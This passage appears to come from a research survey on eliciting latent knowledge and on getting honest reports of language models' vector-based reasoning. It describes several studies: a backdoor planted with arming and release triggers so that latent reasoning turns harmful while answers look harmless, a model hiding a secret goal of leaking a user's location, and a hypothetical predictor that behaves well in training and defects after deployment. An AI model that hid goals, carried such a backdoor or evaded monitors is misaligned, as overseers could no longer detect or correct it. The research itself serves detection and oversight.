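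It is even less clear whether a model that recalls an answer knows that it recalled it. A model can recall an answer without recording that it did so, just as a person can produce a date without noticing whether they remembered it or worked it out. If there is no such record, a direct translator has nothing to translate, and a correct report would have to come from investigating the model. The Qwen model that Li and colleagues trained to predict whether a hint had changed its answer may have learned to investigate itself in this way. If so, the training produced new knowledge instead of eliciting knowledge the model already had.

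The question of what a reasoner is aiming for may not have an answer. On every training problem, the right price is also the answer that earns a good mark, and a simple reasoner may have no aim at all. The question is clearer for a system that plans by predicting the results of several actions and ranking them. Its aim is whatever the ranking favors, and some part of the computation has to represent that. Even then, two different rankings could agree on every case anyone has seen.

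### Steps with no human counterpart

A person and a predictor may describe the vault in very different terms, which Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. For example, the person might describe solid objects while the predictor describes atoms. A predictor might also forecast events from principles about society that never refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the predictor's terms are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and people might not recognise them as concepts. In 2021 they thought language models might already do some of their reasoning in such terms, though they also found it plausible that the models mostly used familiar concepts.

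The predictor and the person describe the same vault, however strange the predictor's terms are. Christiano and colleagues suggest thinking of a translator as taking two steps, from the predictor's terms to reality and from reality to the person's terms. Both descriptions have to fit the real diamond, or they would lead to bad predictions. Reports of reasoning don't have this link. "Find the full price, then take off the discount" describes how people do the sum, but a network can become good at such sums without breaking them into the same steps. The question "What full price did you work out?" may then have no right answer.

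A method that no textbook teaches may still be easy to describe. One part of the reasoner might estimate that a price is between 25 and 30 dollars, while another works out that it is a whole number ending in 7. The reasoner could report this method in one sentence. Reporting would be much harder if the answer came from thousands of small correlations, each of which pushed the price up or down a little.

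Words such as "checked" and "guessed" raise a milder version of the problem. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that knows about viruses and people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests at a party fall ill in the way that people attribute to miasma, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to report miasma, because something real produces the pattern people have noticed. They wouldn't want that report if a poisoner made the guests ill. By the same standard, a reasoner "checked" its answer if a later part of the computation could have caught a mistake, but not if that part could only repeat the answer. However, Christiano and colleagues would never count a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure, because the human concept is too vague, and many words for thinking are vague too.

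*Reflections on Neuralese*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes a more general case for pessimism. It argues that most of the vectors a model reasons in (also called neuralese) may have no compact and faithful description in natural language. A vector is more useful than a token only if it carries information that the token would lose, so reading off the nearest tokens can't explain why the vectors help. Tokens also cover very little of the space that the vectors can occupy.

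However, a report of reasoning doesn't have to describe the whole vector. Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in each latent thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. Removing these directions made every model worse at arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. So the part of a thought that matters for the answer can be much smaller than the thought itself. This leaves less to translate, but the method doesn't reveal what the directions mean.

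A reporter may also find human reasoning steps that the reasoner never took. Christiano and colleagues warn that when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of a model's internals, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for. With enough freedom in how it reads the vectors, a reporter could extract a full price of 36 from a reasoner that never computed one.

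### More than one route at once

A diamond is either in the vault or not, even if the predictor is only 60% sure, but a reasoner can follow several routes to the same answer at once, which researchers call superposition. Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut, suggested that its latent thoughts kept several paths through a puzzle open and gradually settled on the one that led to the goal. Deng, Pang and colleagues make a stronger claim in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025). They trained models to reason in chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter than written ones, and the models did better on six sets of maths problems. They conclude that the latent process combines several chains instead of compressing one.

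If that is right, a report that names one route is incomplete even if the model did use that route. Labels taken from written solutions would be incomplete too, because a written solution follows a single route.

Aswal and colleagues found weaker evidence for superposition. On the puzzles, Coconut's latent thoughts appeared to search in the way Hao and colleagues described, but so did a model with fixed tokens in place of latent thoughts. Most of the probability was on steps that led to the goal, whereas a model holding several paths open should also have given weight to wrong ones. In arithmetic, few latent thoughts held more than one intermediate result.

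Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), also found that a Coconut model took its answers straight from the question. But a model they trained from scratch showed signs of superposition, with latent thoughts that held both the correct next step and other possible ones. Most published latent reasoners start as ordinary language models, so their reasoning may look more like a single written solution than the reasoning of models that learn to reason in vectors from the beginning.

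It is also harder to define what an answer depended on when the reasoner had several routes to it. Suppose the pens reasoner works out both 36 and 2.25, and either is enough to produce 27. The answer changes only if researchers delete both numbers, so researchers who delete one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. A reporter that has to name one step can't accurately report that the reasoner had two sufficient routes.

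### Order and dependence

A report of reasoning describes which results the reasoner reached, when it reached them, and which ones led to the answer. In the puzzle about Carmen, the crosswords take 30 minutes, the sudokus take 40, and the total is 70. A report that the reasoner added 30 and 40 to get 70 would have all three numbers right, but it would still be wrong if the reasoner settled on 70 while reading the question and represented 30 and 40 only afterwards.

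A model like Coconut produces latent thoughts one at a time, and a later thought can't affect an earlier one, so researchers know exactly when each vector appeared. This helps establish the order of the reasoning only if the thoughts differ from one another. Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each latent thought from the ones before it. On the puzzles, for three of their four models, copying the previous thought worked about as well as any rule they could fit, so the thoughts barely changed and there was hardly any sequence to report. On arithmetic, the thoughts of Coconut and CODI did change from step to step.

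To measure dependence, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing. They ran a model on one problem, which gave a clean run, and on another with a different answer, which gave a corrupted run. They then repeated the corrupted run with some of the clean run's hidden states put back, and measured how far this moved the output towards the clean one:

$$\text{IE}=1-\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

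KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a run's predictions are from those of the clean run, and IE is the indirect effect. If KL is 4 for the corrupted run and 1 for the patched run, the IE is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. An IE of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean output, and 0 means it had no effect.

On the puzzles, restoring the latent thoughts had no effect, while restoring the hidden states at the question's tokens recovered much of the clean output. On arithmetic, restoring any single latent thought helped a little, and restoring all of them together had the largest effect in Coconut and CODI, even though the question was still corrupted. The arithmetic answers therefore depended on the latent thoughts, but far more on all of them together than on any one. A report such as "it got 27 from 36" describes a single step and would leave out much of that dependence.

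Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, also changed the latent thoughts of Coconut and CODI one step at a time. According to Aswal and colleagues' summary, the results show that influence is uneven across steps and doesn't simply pass from each step to the next. They also note a gap between when the output starts to favour an answer and when the latent thoughts commit to one. If so, a model asked when it decided could defensibly name either point.

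### A valid derivation may not be the one the model used

The best reason to think reasoning is easy to report is that written solutions often have a counterpart in the latent thoughts. A person can write down a good derivation for a maths problem and check it line by line, but may have no idea what a correct report of a fact about the world would look like.

Checking a derivation shows only that the answer follows from the question. The line "12 × 3 = 36, and 36 × 0.75 = 27" is correct whether or not the reasoner calculated the answer that way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim that the models used the solutions they found in the latent thoughts.

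Validity can even count against the true report. The table adds a case in which the reasoner forgets the discount and answers 36.

| What the reasoner did | True report | Is the true report a valid solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, then discounted | 12 × 3 = 36, then 36 × 0.75 = 27 | Yes |
| Discounted, then multiplied | 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, then 2.25 × 12 = 27 | Yes |
| Recalled a leaked answer | Remembered 27 | No, it has no steps |
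| Forgot the discount | 12 × 3 = 36, then stopped | No, it leaves out a step |

A checker that accepted only valid solutions would reject the true report in each of the last two rows, which are the cases an auditor most needs to hear about. The diamond example doesn't have this problem, because "the diamond is gone" is as acceptable a report as "the diamond is there".

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also have evidence that a model can have latent thoughts without benefiting from them. They trained single models that could answer immediately, after writing out their steps, or after latent thoughts. On arithmetic, Coconut's latent thoughts gave almost no advantage over answering immediately, with a difference of less than one percentage point on both GPT-2 and Llama. Writing out the steps was better by 19 and 29 points, respectively. With CODI, latent thoughts beat immediate answers by about 6 points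 on GPT-2 but lost by about 2 on Llama. If latent thoughts don't improve a model's answers, finding a valid solution in them is weak evidence that the model used it.

A plausible derivation can still be useful. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that written chains of thought aren't always faithful either, yet they have helped people catch models cheating on their training tasks. They treat a decoded solution as a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. This is reasonable if someone then tests the hypothesis, which matters most when a clean-looking solution would otherwise end the investigation. Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which readings of a model's hidden states suggested a strategy, but changing the states showed that the model's behaviour didn't rely on it.

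### Experiments on the reasoner

Such a hypothesis is much easier to test for reasoning than for a theft, because researchers can copy a reasoner and run it on the same problem as often as they like, whereas the vault's owner can't rerun the robbery with one detail changed.

Researchers could test whether the reasoner computed 2.25 × 12 by changing the latent thought to hold 2.50 instead of 2.25. If it did, its answer should change from 27 to 30. They could test whether it computed 36 × 0.75 by changing 36 to 40, which should also change the answer to 30. An answer of exactly 30 would be strong evidence that the reasoner used the changed number, because random damage to a latent thought would be unlikely to produce it.

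If the answer stays at 27, the result is harder to interpret. The reasoner may not use the number, another route may compensate for the change, or the change may get lost between the latent thoughts and the words. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers could identify task information in a model's latent thoughts, but pushing those thoughts in task-related directions influenced the output much less than doing the same in a written chain of thought. The model's output distribution also changed abruptly where it switched from latent thoughts to language. The paper suggests that changes made during latent reasoning may fail to carry over to the text.

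This could affect self-reports as well. A self-report converts vectors into words, and if that conversion loses information, a model could reason with information missing from its report. The effect on experiments may be worse, because the same loss could make a thought look irrelevant to the answer and also keep it out of the report.

Experiments can also improve the reporter. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models to report their own activations, such as how active a particular neuron was at the word "hello". A model might learn to guess the number from the text without drawing on the neuron, much as a human simulator explains an answer from the question. As the title indicates, training with interventions on the model reduces this kind of shortcut. Researchers can measure and change the neuron's exact activity,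 which makes it an excellent known-answer case. But people rarely want to know a neuron's activity, and researchers can't directly set the things people do care about, such as whether the reasoner recalled its answer.

Aswal and colleagues add that changing a hidden state can put a model into a condition that never occurs in ordinary use, and that several mechanisms may fit the same result. They consider an effect on behaviour necessary but not sufficient for showing how a model works. An imperfect experiment can still refute a false report of reasoning, whereas the vault's owner cannot run a comparable experiment on a theft that has already happened.

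### Asking about consequences instead

Much of this difficulty disappears if nobody needs to know the reasoning, just as the vault's owner could reject a plan without understanding it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a complicated factory that AIs are building in Tanzania. People would need to know whether it was making tiny drones to kill them, but not how the AIs reasoned. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to learn, people can work out later what else they want.

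Many questions about reasoning can be replaced with questions about consequences. Whether the pens reasoner recalled its answer matters mainly because a reasoner that relies on recall will fail on new problems, and people can test that directly. Someone who suspects sandbagging wants to know whether the model was trying, but for most purposes it is enough to know whether it would do better after more training on the task. For a model that writes software, "Did you mean to deceive me?" can become "Does this program send my passwords to anyone else?" These replacement questions are about the world, and they show most of the signs of knowledge on the list.

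The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether a model's output was produced for the normal reason. Researchers would collect cases in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and find an explanation of how the model's internals lead it to predict that image. They would then check whether the same explanation applies in a new case. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, the explanation shouldn't apply, even though the image is identical.

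This question is about the model's reasoning, but its answer is yes or no, so no reporter has to put the steps into words. The Center suggests practising on language models. For example, a model may agree that at least one of two statements is true because it believes the first, or because it believes the second. A good method should distinguish these cases without asking the model.

In the pens example, the normal reason for an answer would be calculation, and a leaked answer should stand out. The method needs a collection of cases in which every answer was produced in the normal way, which is hard to guarantee for a latent reasoner. If some leaked answers got into the collection unnoticed, recall would count as normal too. The 2.25 route is harmless, but it might also set off an alarm because it is rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names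 finding good enough explanations as the likely main technical risk in the Center's plan. The Center has an intuition for why the other parts should be possible, including checking whether an output came about because of a given explanation, but not for this one.

### Plans and motives

Asking about consequences works less well when people wouldn't recognise the harm. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and designs a ten-second advert for one viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Nothing happens along the way that the viewer would object to. Narrow elicitation wouldn't flag the advert, because it can't distinguish a plan that works for reasons people don't understand from ordinary chance. A report of the marketer's reasoning would expose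 the plan.

Christiano and colleagues hope to identify a suspicious advert without anyone understanding how it works. Before seeing any advert, the viewer has no strong preference about which one to watch. An AI could predict how the viewer would turn out after each of many adverts, and would find that almost every version of the viewer thinks a world full of paperclips is a bad idea. The one advert that produced a different view would then look suspicious. This requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and they say it will take much more work to find out whether the idea is viable.

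A model's motives matter most when the consequences include its own later choices. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a predictor that wants paperclips and works out that it must predict videos accurately to survive training. All its predictions in training are correct, so honest answers about them would reveal nothing wrong. After deployment, it starts making false predictions to help a robot rebellion. The Center hopes its method could catch the switch because a different mechanism would be producing the predictions. It accepts that this might be too late in some high-stakes settings, where even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

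One commenter on the forum post *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* argued that a written chain of thought lets developers train on a small part of the process that produces an answer, as well as on the answer itself. Most of the computation happens elsewhere, and training on the written reasoning risks teaching the model to write reasoning that only looks good. The commenter still preferred this to latent reasoning, where developers can't see the process at all.

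A translator trained on a model's latent thoughts wouldn't necessarily reveal the model's motive. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes earlier research in which two cooperating programs exchanged vector messages about which of two bird pictures had a star on it. The researchers had no dictionary, so they trained a translator to infer the situation that had produced each message. The post applies the same method to a model given the request "Please write me secure code". One copy of the model might think "I'm going to faithfully implement this code", and another "I'm going to deceive the user while implementing this code". Because the same request produced both thoughts, a translator that had learned its task perfectly would translate both as the request.

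## How far reporters trained on known answers generalise

A direct translator and a human simulator give the same reports on known-answer cases, so an experiment can only tell them apart on other cases. Researchers can withhold the right answers to some harder or less trustworthy cases during training and use them only to score the reporter. Most experiments of this kind deal with facts about the world, and two from 2023 established the basic design.

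### Alice's answers and Bob's answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. They built 12 sets of true-or-false questions and gave Bob a rule for each. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 41 = 74. They trained eight models on each set, 96 in all, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

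Their reporter was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get one score. A high score means the statement is probably true. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, where two rules fit the labels equally well: "the statement is true" and "the model will call the statement true". The rules give different answers only when Bob appears. This is the choice between a translator and a human simulator, except that the second rule copies the model's output instead of a person's beliefs.

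They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They then worked out how much of the possible gain the probe achieved:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{floor}}}$$

*A* is the AUROC. The floor comes from a probe that learned Bob's mistakes from his prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe that learned the true answers from Alice's prompts.

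The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores when it moved from Alice's prompts to Bob's. Mallen and colleagues also ran a harder test, training probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about three quarters of the gap. The weakest recovered just over half. So probes trained only on easy cases with honest answers mostly tracked the truth on hard cases where the model's answer was false.

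Probes on the middle layers usually gave the true answer, but some on later layers gave whatever answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on familiar examples. They could find this layer without answers to Bob's questions. Results also varied by subject, with the best method recovering 81% of the gap on addition but only 40% on science questions.

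They also built a simple version of the anomaly detector that the Alignment Research Center proposed. It learned from Alice's easy questions what probe scores normally look like, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

These results are encouraging for training a translator, but a linear probe is too simple to imitate a person's reasoning. It could hardly have become a human simulator unless the model had already computed what a person would think. A reporter that writes sentences has much more capacity to learn that imitation. The models also had to give the right answers to Alice's prompts, so nothing pushed them to lose the ability to compute them. A probe trained on true answers did almost as well on Bob's prompts (0.86) as on Alice's (0.87).

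### Faked measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond object and then runs a few actions by a protector and a robber. Three checks then measure the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and look for the word "Diamond" in its printed description. In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but all three checks pass because a rock of the same hardness stays behind and the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two checks.

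The researchers trained a small model to predict the checks' results, then tried to turn it into a detector for the diamond. They had 5,000 trusted programs that used only simple actions, which never fool the checks, so a pass always meant the diamond was there. Another 20,000 programs could also include trickier actions, and in 10% of these the checks all passed without a diamond. The researchers scored the detector by its AUROC at separating real successes from faked ones. A detector that only repeated the checks' results would score 0.5.

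Three more datasets were made in the same way. One consists of stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor instead. Another contains programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, and the last contains edited texts.

The simplest method is to train on the trusted examples and hope that the result generalises. Probes trained this way scored well below 0.5 on the untrusted stories, so they tended to rate faked successes as more genuine than real ones.

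Other methods also used the untrusted examples, without their answers. One trained a probe to recognise cases where the checks disagreed, since someone may have tried and failed to tamper with a vault that passes two checks but fails the third. This worked best on the stories, though it did much worse than a detector trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple ones, but Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap as small in one place and large in another. No method helped much with the faulty programs, partly because the models could barely predict the test results.

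Disagreement between visible signs could also help with latent reasoning. For example, SELR decoded a correct solution from latent thoughts that had led to a wrong answer, and that mismatch is the same kind of clue. But Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering by hand instead of training an AI that learned to tamper, and they consider the diamond programs their least realistic dataset.

### From easy questions to hard ones

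A probe only has to read an answer that the model has already worked out, whereas a model learning to answer harder questions has to produce new answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) measured this second kind of transfer by sorting questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, training models on some levels and testing them on others. Training helped less as the gap between the training and test levels grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier than the training questions.

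A human simulator's reports should get worse as problems get harder, but a translator's might not, because a translator reads the reasoner's work instead of redoing it. Hard problems could therefore be useful for telling the two apart, if someone has the correct reports for them.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, avoid the jump from easy to hard by using no outside labels at all. Their method lets a pretrained model label its own data and searches for the set of labels that fits together best:

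$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

Here *xᵢ* is an example, *yᵢ* its label and *D* the whole labelled set. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. *I(D)* counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

This method did as well as training on correct labels at judging maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions. Another test was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, the same as training on the correct labels. People could not have labelled this data well, but correct labels were available because the bloggers had stated their own gender.

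The method fails when the right concept isn't already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which poem in each pair was better. The model did no better than chance, as they expected, because nothing in the task pointed to the sun.

This method could fail in a less obvious way on reports of reasoning. Suppose a model uses it to label reports on the 1,000 pens problems. A set of labels that gives the textbook solution for every problem is easy to predict and has no contradictions. The true set has 10 exceptions, where the reasoner discounted a single pen first. Unless the model can tell from its latent thoughts which 10 are different, the exceptions make the true set harder to predict, and the method selects the human simulator's labels.

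#### Data designed to mislead

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods, along with probes trained on easy questions, on data with features that could distract them. In one test, the model saw a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. When the distraction was extra punctuation in one of the solutions, accuracy fell by less than 5 points for most of them. Almost every method sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even though the prompt asked whether each one was factually correct.

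The agreeing character is close to what a human simulator tracks, since it represents someone's opinion about the answer. A method that finds whatever is most prominent in a model's hidden states may find that opinion before it finds the truth.

Canavan and colleagues also varied how many malicious examples the training data contained in a task that required ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no method that learned from them scored above an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained only to judge simple statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, because it didn't depend on the mix of commands. The same approach reached only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. Training on easy cases can therefore transfer surprisingly far, but perhaps only in a model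 that represents truth similarly across subjects.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which are neither true nor false. A good method would be sure about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every method was about as confident on both. A reporter of reasoning would often face questions with no right answer. For example, if a reasoner recalled the price of the pens instead of calculating it, a reporter asked which number the reasoner worked out first would be wrong to name any number confidently. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining methods, which helped in some cases but not reliably.

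### Training models to admit mistakes

The experiments so far read a yes or no from a model, but Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to confess in words. They used each of 385 school-level questions twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The training also taught the model to produce the wrong answers itself.

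The researchers then gave the model tasks with a secret second goal and told it to keep that goal confidential. One task was to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. They questioned the model after runs of 20 to 150 turns.

The researchers scored the confessions using F1, which combines the share of hidden goals the questioning found with the share of confessions that were genuine, and has a maximum of 1. The original GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden goal every time and scored 0, while the trained model averaged 0.98. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. When the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use, the share of details stayed the same on three of the four tasks. The model had only learned to admit small factual errors, but this generalised to admitting much worse things in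 a very different setting.

Li, Phuong and Tan then tested whether the training labels needed to match the truth or the model's own belief. They found difficult questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same mistake, so its belief and the truth disagreed. When they trained it to make admissions that matched the truth, the honest behaviour mostly failed to carry over to hidden goals. Training it on admissions that matched its own belief restored much of this generalisation, but not all.

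That result is a problem for reporters trained on written traces, because a trace can contradict what the reasoner did. Training on such labels might teach the model that "explain your reasoning" means "write what the labeller would write", and the model might then do the same in other cases. The experiment concerned beliefs about facts, so applying it to reasoning is a guess, but it suggests that the quality of the labels matters more than their number.

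The confessions also came from a fairly easy kind of hidden knowledge, because the secret goal was written in the prompt. The model could repeat the goal without examining its own workings, and it described its instructions even when it had failed to carry them out. Confessing meant disobeying the order to keep quiet. In a separate test, the training reduced how often the model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests, from 72% to 61%. Li, Phuong and Tan think this reduction contributed to the confessions but probably wasn't the main cause. They warn that a model may find it harder to describe goals it picks up in training.

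Some evidence supports that warning. Models can start misbehaving broadly after training on narrow harmful data, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that what such models report about themselves can differ from how they behave, depending on the subject of the harmful data. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what it knows, on the grounds that an internal persona can use the model's hidden states directly, though it may not.

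### Misaligned reasoning planted in latent thoughts

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, applied this kind of experiment to latent reasoning. The aim was to build a model whose latent reasoning is about doing harm but whose answers are harmless, and then test whether a probe could detect the harmful reasoning.

Ramjee began with 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a social norm, a moral action and an immoral one. For each scenario, GPT-4o wrote two chains of five reasoning steps, one that takes the norm seriously and one that considers deception and harmful options. Ramjee then trained GPT-2 on these chains, following Coconut's training stages.

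The training also planted a backdoor with two triggers, which are special tokens in the prompt. The arming trigger came with immoral reasoning but a moral answer, and the release trigger had no effect without the arming trigger.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Share of training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 40% | 94.2% |
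| Arming only | Immoral | Moral | 20% | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | Moral | 20% | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 20% | 12.4% |

This design provides labels without requiring anyone to interpret a vector. Ramjee counts a run as armed if adding the release trigger would make the model's answer immoral. With only the arming trigger, the answers look almost exactly like those of a harmless model, so a monitor that reads answers would detect nothing wrong.

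Ramjee trained a separate linear probe for each of the model's six latent thoughts to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger, two cases in which the model gives different answers. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish runs with only the arming trigger from runs with no trigger, using 1,000 new scenarios. The answers are alike in these runs, and guessing would score 50%.

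| Latent thought | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the conditions used in training | 97.2% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on the new pair of conditions | 89.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

Ramjee cites accuracy above 88% across all the thoughts as evidence of transfer, but that figure fits the first row. On the new conditions, accuracy exceeds 88% only on the first thought and is close to chance on the last. Ramjee suggests that the model plans first and suppresses the plan later. The path of the armed thoughts starts near that of runs that end in an immoral answer and drifts towards that of harmless runs. If the model does plan first and suppress the plan later, a monitor should concentrate on the early thoughts.

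A simpler explanation is that the probe detects a trace of the arming trigger, which appears in every armed run of both the training and test pairs and never in the harmless runs. Comparing two conditions that both contain the release trigger stops the probe from relying on that token, but not on the arming one. A probe that detected only this trace would also transfer, and it would do best on the first thought if the trace faded with each step.

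To help separate the explanations, researchers could insert the latent thoughts from an armed run into a run on the same scenario with only the release trigger. If the answer became immoral, the thoughts would be carrying the plan. If it stayed moral, the model might be reacting to the trigger in the prompt, and the probe might be too. This test matters especially for Coconut, because GPT-2 versions of it have often answered puzzles without using their latent thoughts.

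The experiment also does not show how the probe would do on unfamiliar kinds of misaligned reasoning. The test scenarios were new, but they came from the same collection as the training scenarios, and the same trigger produced the immoral reasoning. A harder test would train one model with several arming triggers, such as one for deceiving people and another for stealing, and leave some of them out of the probe's training. Ramjee says misalignment that arises without a backdoor may look different, and that the results may not hold for larger models or other latent designs.

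Even a fairly accurate detector could be hard to use if misaligned runs are rare. Suppose it catches 89% of armed runs and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones, and one run in 1,000 is armed. Among 100,000 runs, it would catch 89 of the 100 armed ones and raise about 11,000 false alarms. Ramjee hopes that future work will use the probe's direction to steer the model away from misaligned reasoning, but *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* gives reason to doubt that steering latent thoughts would change the text much.

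Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, sampled five attempts at each training problem from Huginn, the looped transformer from Maryland, and trained a small classifier to predict from the states after each pass whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was close to 1 on simple maths problems and about 0.8 on programming. Accuracy improved as the classifier saw more passes, up to a plateau, whereas Ramjee's signal was strongest at the start. The best passes to monitor may depend on the model and the monitor's purpose.

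Du and colleagues report that their classifier also works across subjects, so some information about latent reasoning generalises. But a classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct doesn't report the reasoning behind it. In the pens example, the calculated 27 and the leaked 27 are both correct, so a perfect classifier would label both correct.

### The missing experiment

No published test appears to train a reporter of latent reasoning on easy problems and score it on hard ones, or train it on honest runs and score it on runs that took a shortcut. The nearest work is probably *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026). They compress written solutions into eight vectors and train a decoder to turn the vectors back into steps. A second model produces such vectors from the question alone, by refining random noise, and then answers.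 So the decoder learns from vectors whose contents are known and later reads vectors that the second model produced itself.

In one version of the system, the decoder reproduced 96.8% of new written solutions exactly. On vectors the model generated, the decoded solutions reached the right answer for 53.2% of test problems, compared with 47.1% for the model's own answers. So for at least 6% of the problems, the decoded solution had the right answer when the model's answer was wrong. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can turn a vector close to a valid one into a well-formed solution. This helps solve problems, but a reporter that corrects faulty reasoning would hide the mistakes people most want to know about.

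The parts for a fuller test already exist. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) train on ordinary school maths problems and test on harder ones with bigger numbers and more complicated steps, but they score only the answers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) and SELR both provide reasoners with a trained way to put latent thoughts into words.

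Latent reasoners also take shortcuts that nobody planted. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that Coconut exploits biases in its training data and distracting material in the prompt. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) shows how to detect such runs by editing a graph puzzle and checking whether the model's answer follows the change. On this measure, a model that writes out its steps scored 0.725, Coconut 0.166 and CODI 0.038, so both latent reasoners often kept their old answers.

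An experiment could start with a reasoner trained on arithmetic, where latent thoughts have a measurable effect on the answer. The researchers would train it further on several thousand bare questions and answers so that it could recall those answers, and then freeze it to keep the reporter's training from changing its reasoning. To label a run, they would change a number in the question and, separately, a number in a latent thought. If the answer follows both changes, the run counts as calculated. If it follows neither, it counts as recalled, and the researchers would set aside the unclear cases. They could then train and test the reporter in several ways:

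| Runs used to train the reporter | Runs used to test it | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems, calculated and recalled | Hard problems, calculated and recalled | Whether honest reports carry over to harder problems |
| Problems of any difficulty, calculated only | Recalled answers | Whether the reporter abandons the expected solution when it is false |
| Calculated and recalled answers | Answers that depend on a distracting detail in the question | Whether the reporter recognises a new kind of shortcut |

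Of the three tests, training a reporter only on calculated answers and testing it on recalled ones is closest to the SmartVault, where nobody can label the cases that matter. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the reporter might not have learned that "I remembered it" was an acceptable reply. The other two tests avoid this difficulty because the reporter has seen examples of both kinds of reply in training.

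Each test also needs scores to compare the reporter's with. A second model, trained on the same labels but shown only the question and the answer, would show how well a human simulator could do. To find the best achievable score, researchers could train another reporter on the correct labels for the test runs and score it on separate runs of the same kind. Mallen and colleagues' formula then gives the share of the gap between these two scores that the original reporter recovers. If the simulator identifies 50% of the runs correctly, the best achievable score is 90% and the reporter gets 60%, the reporter has recovered a quarter of the gap. If the best achievable score is no better than the simulator's, the latent thoughts may hold no readable record of the shortcut, so a poor result wouldn't show that the reporter was ignoring one.

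The model that Aswal and colleagues trained with fixed tokens in place of latent thoughts would be a useful control. If the reporter gave equally detailed accounts of step-by-step latent reasoning for this model, the details would have to come from something other than latent thoughts.

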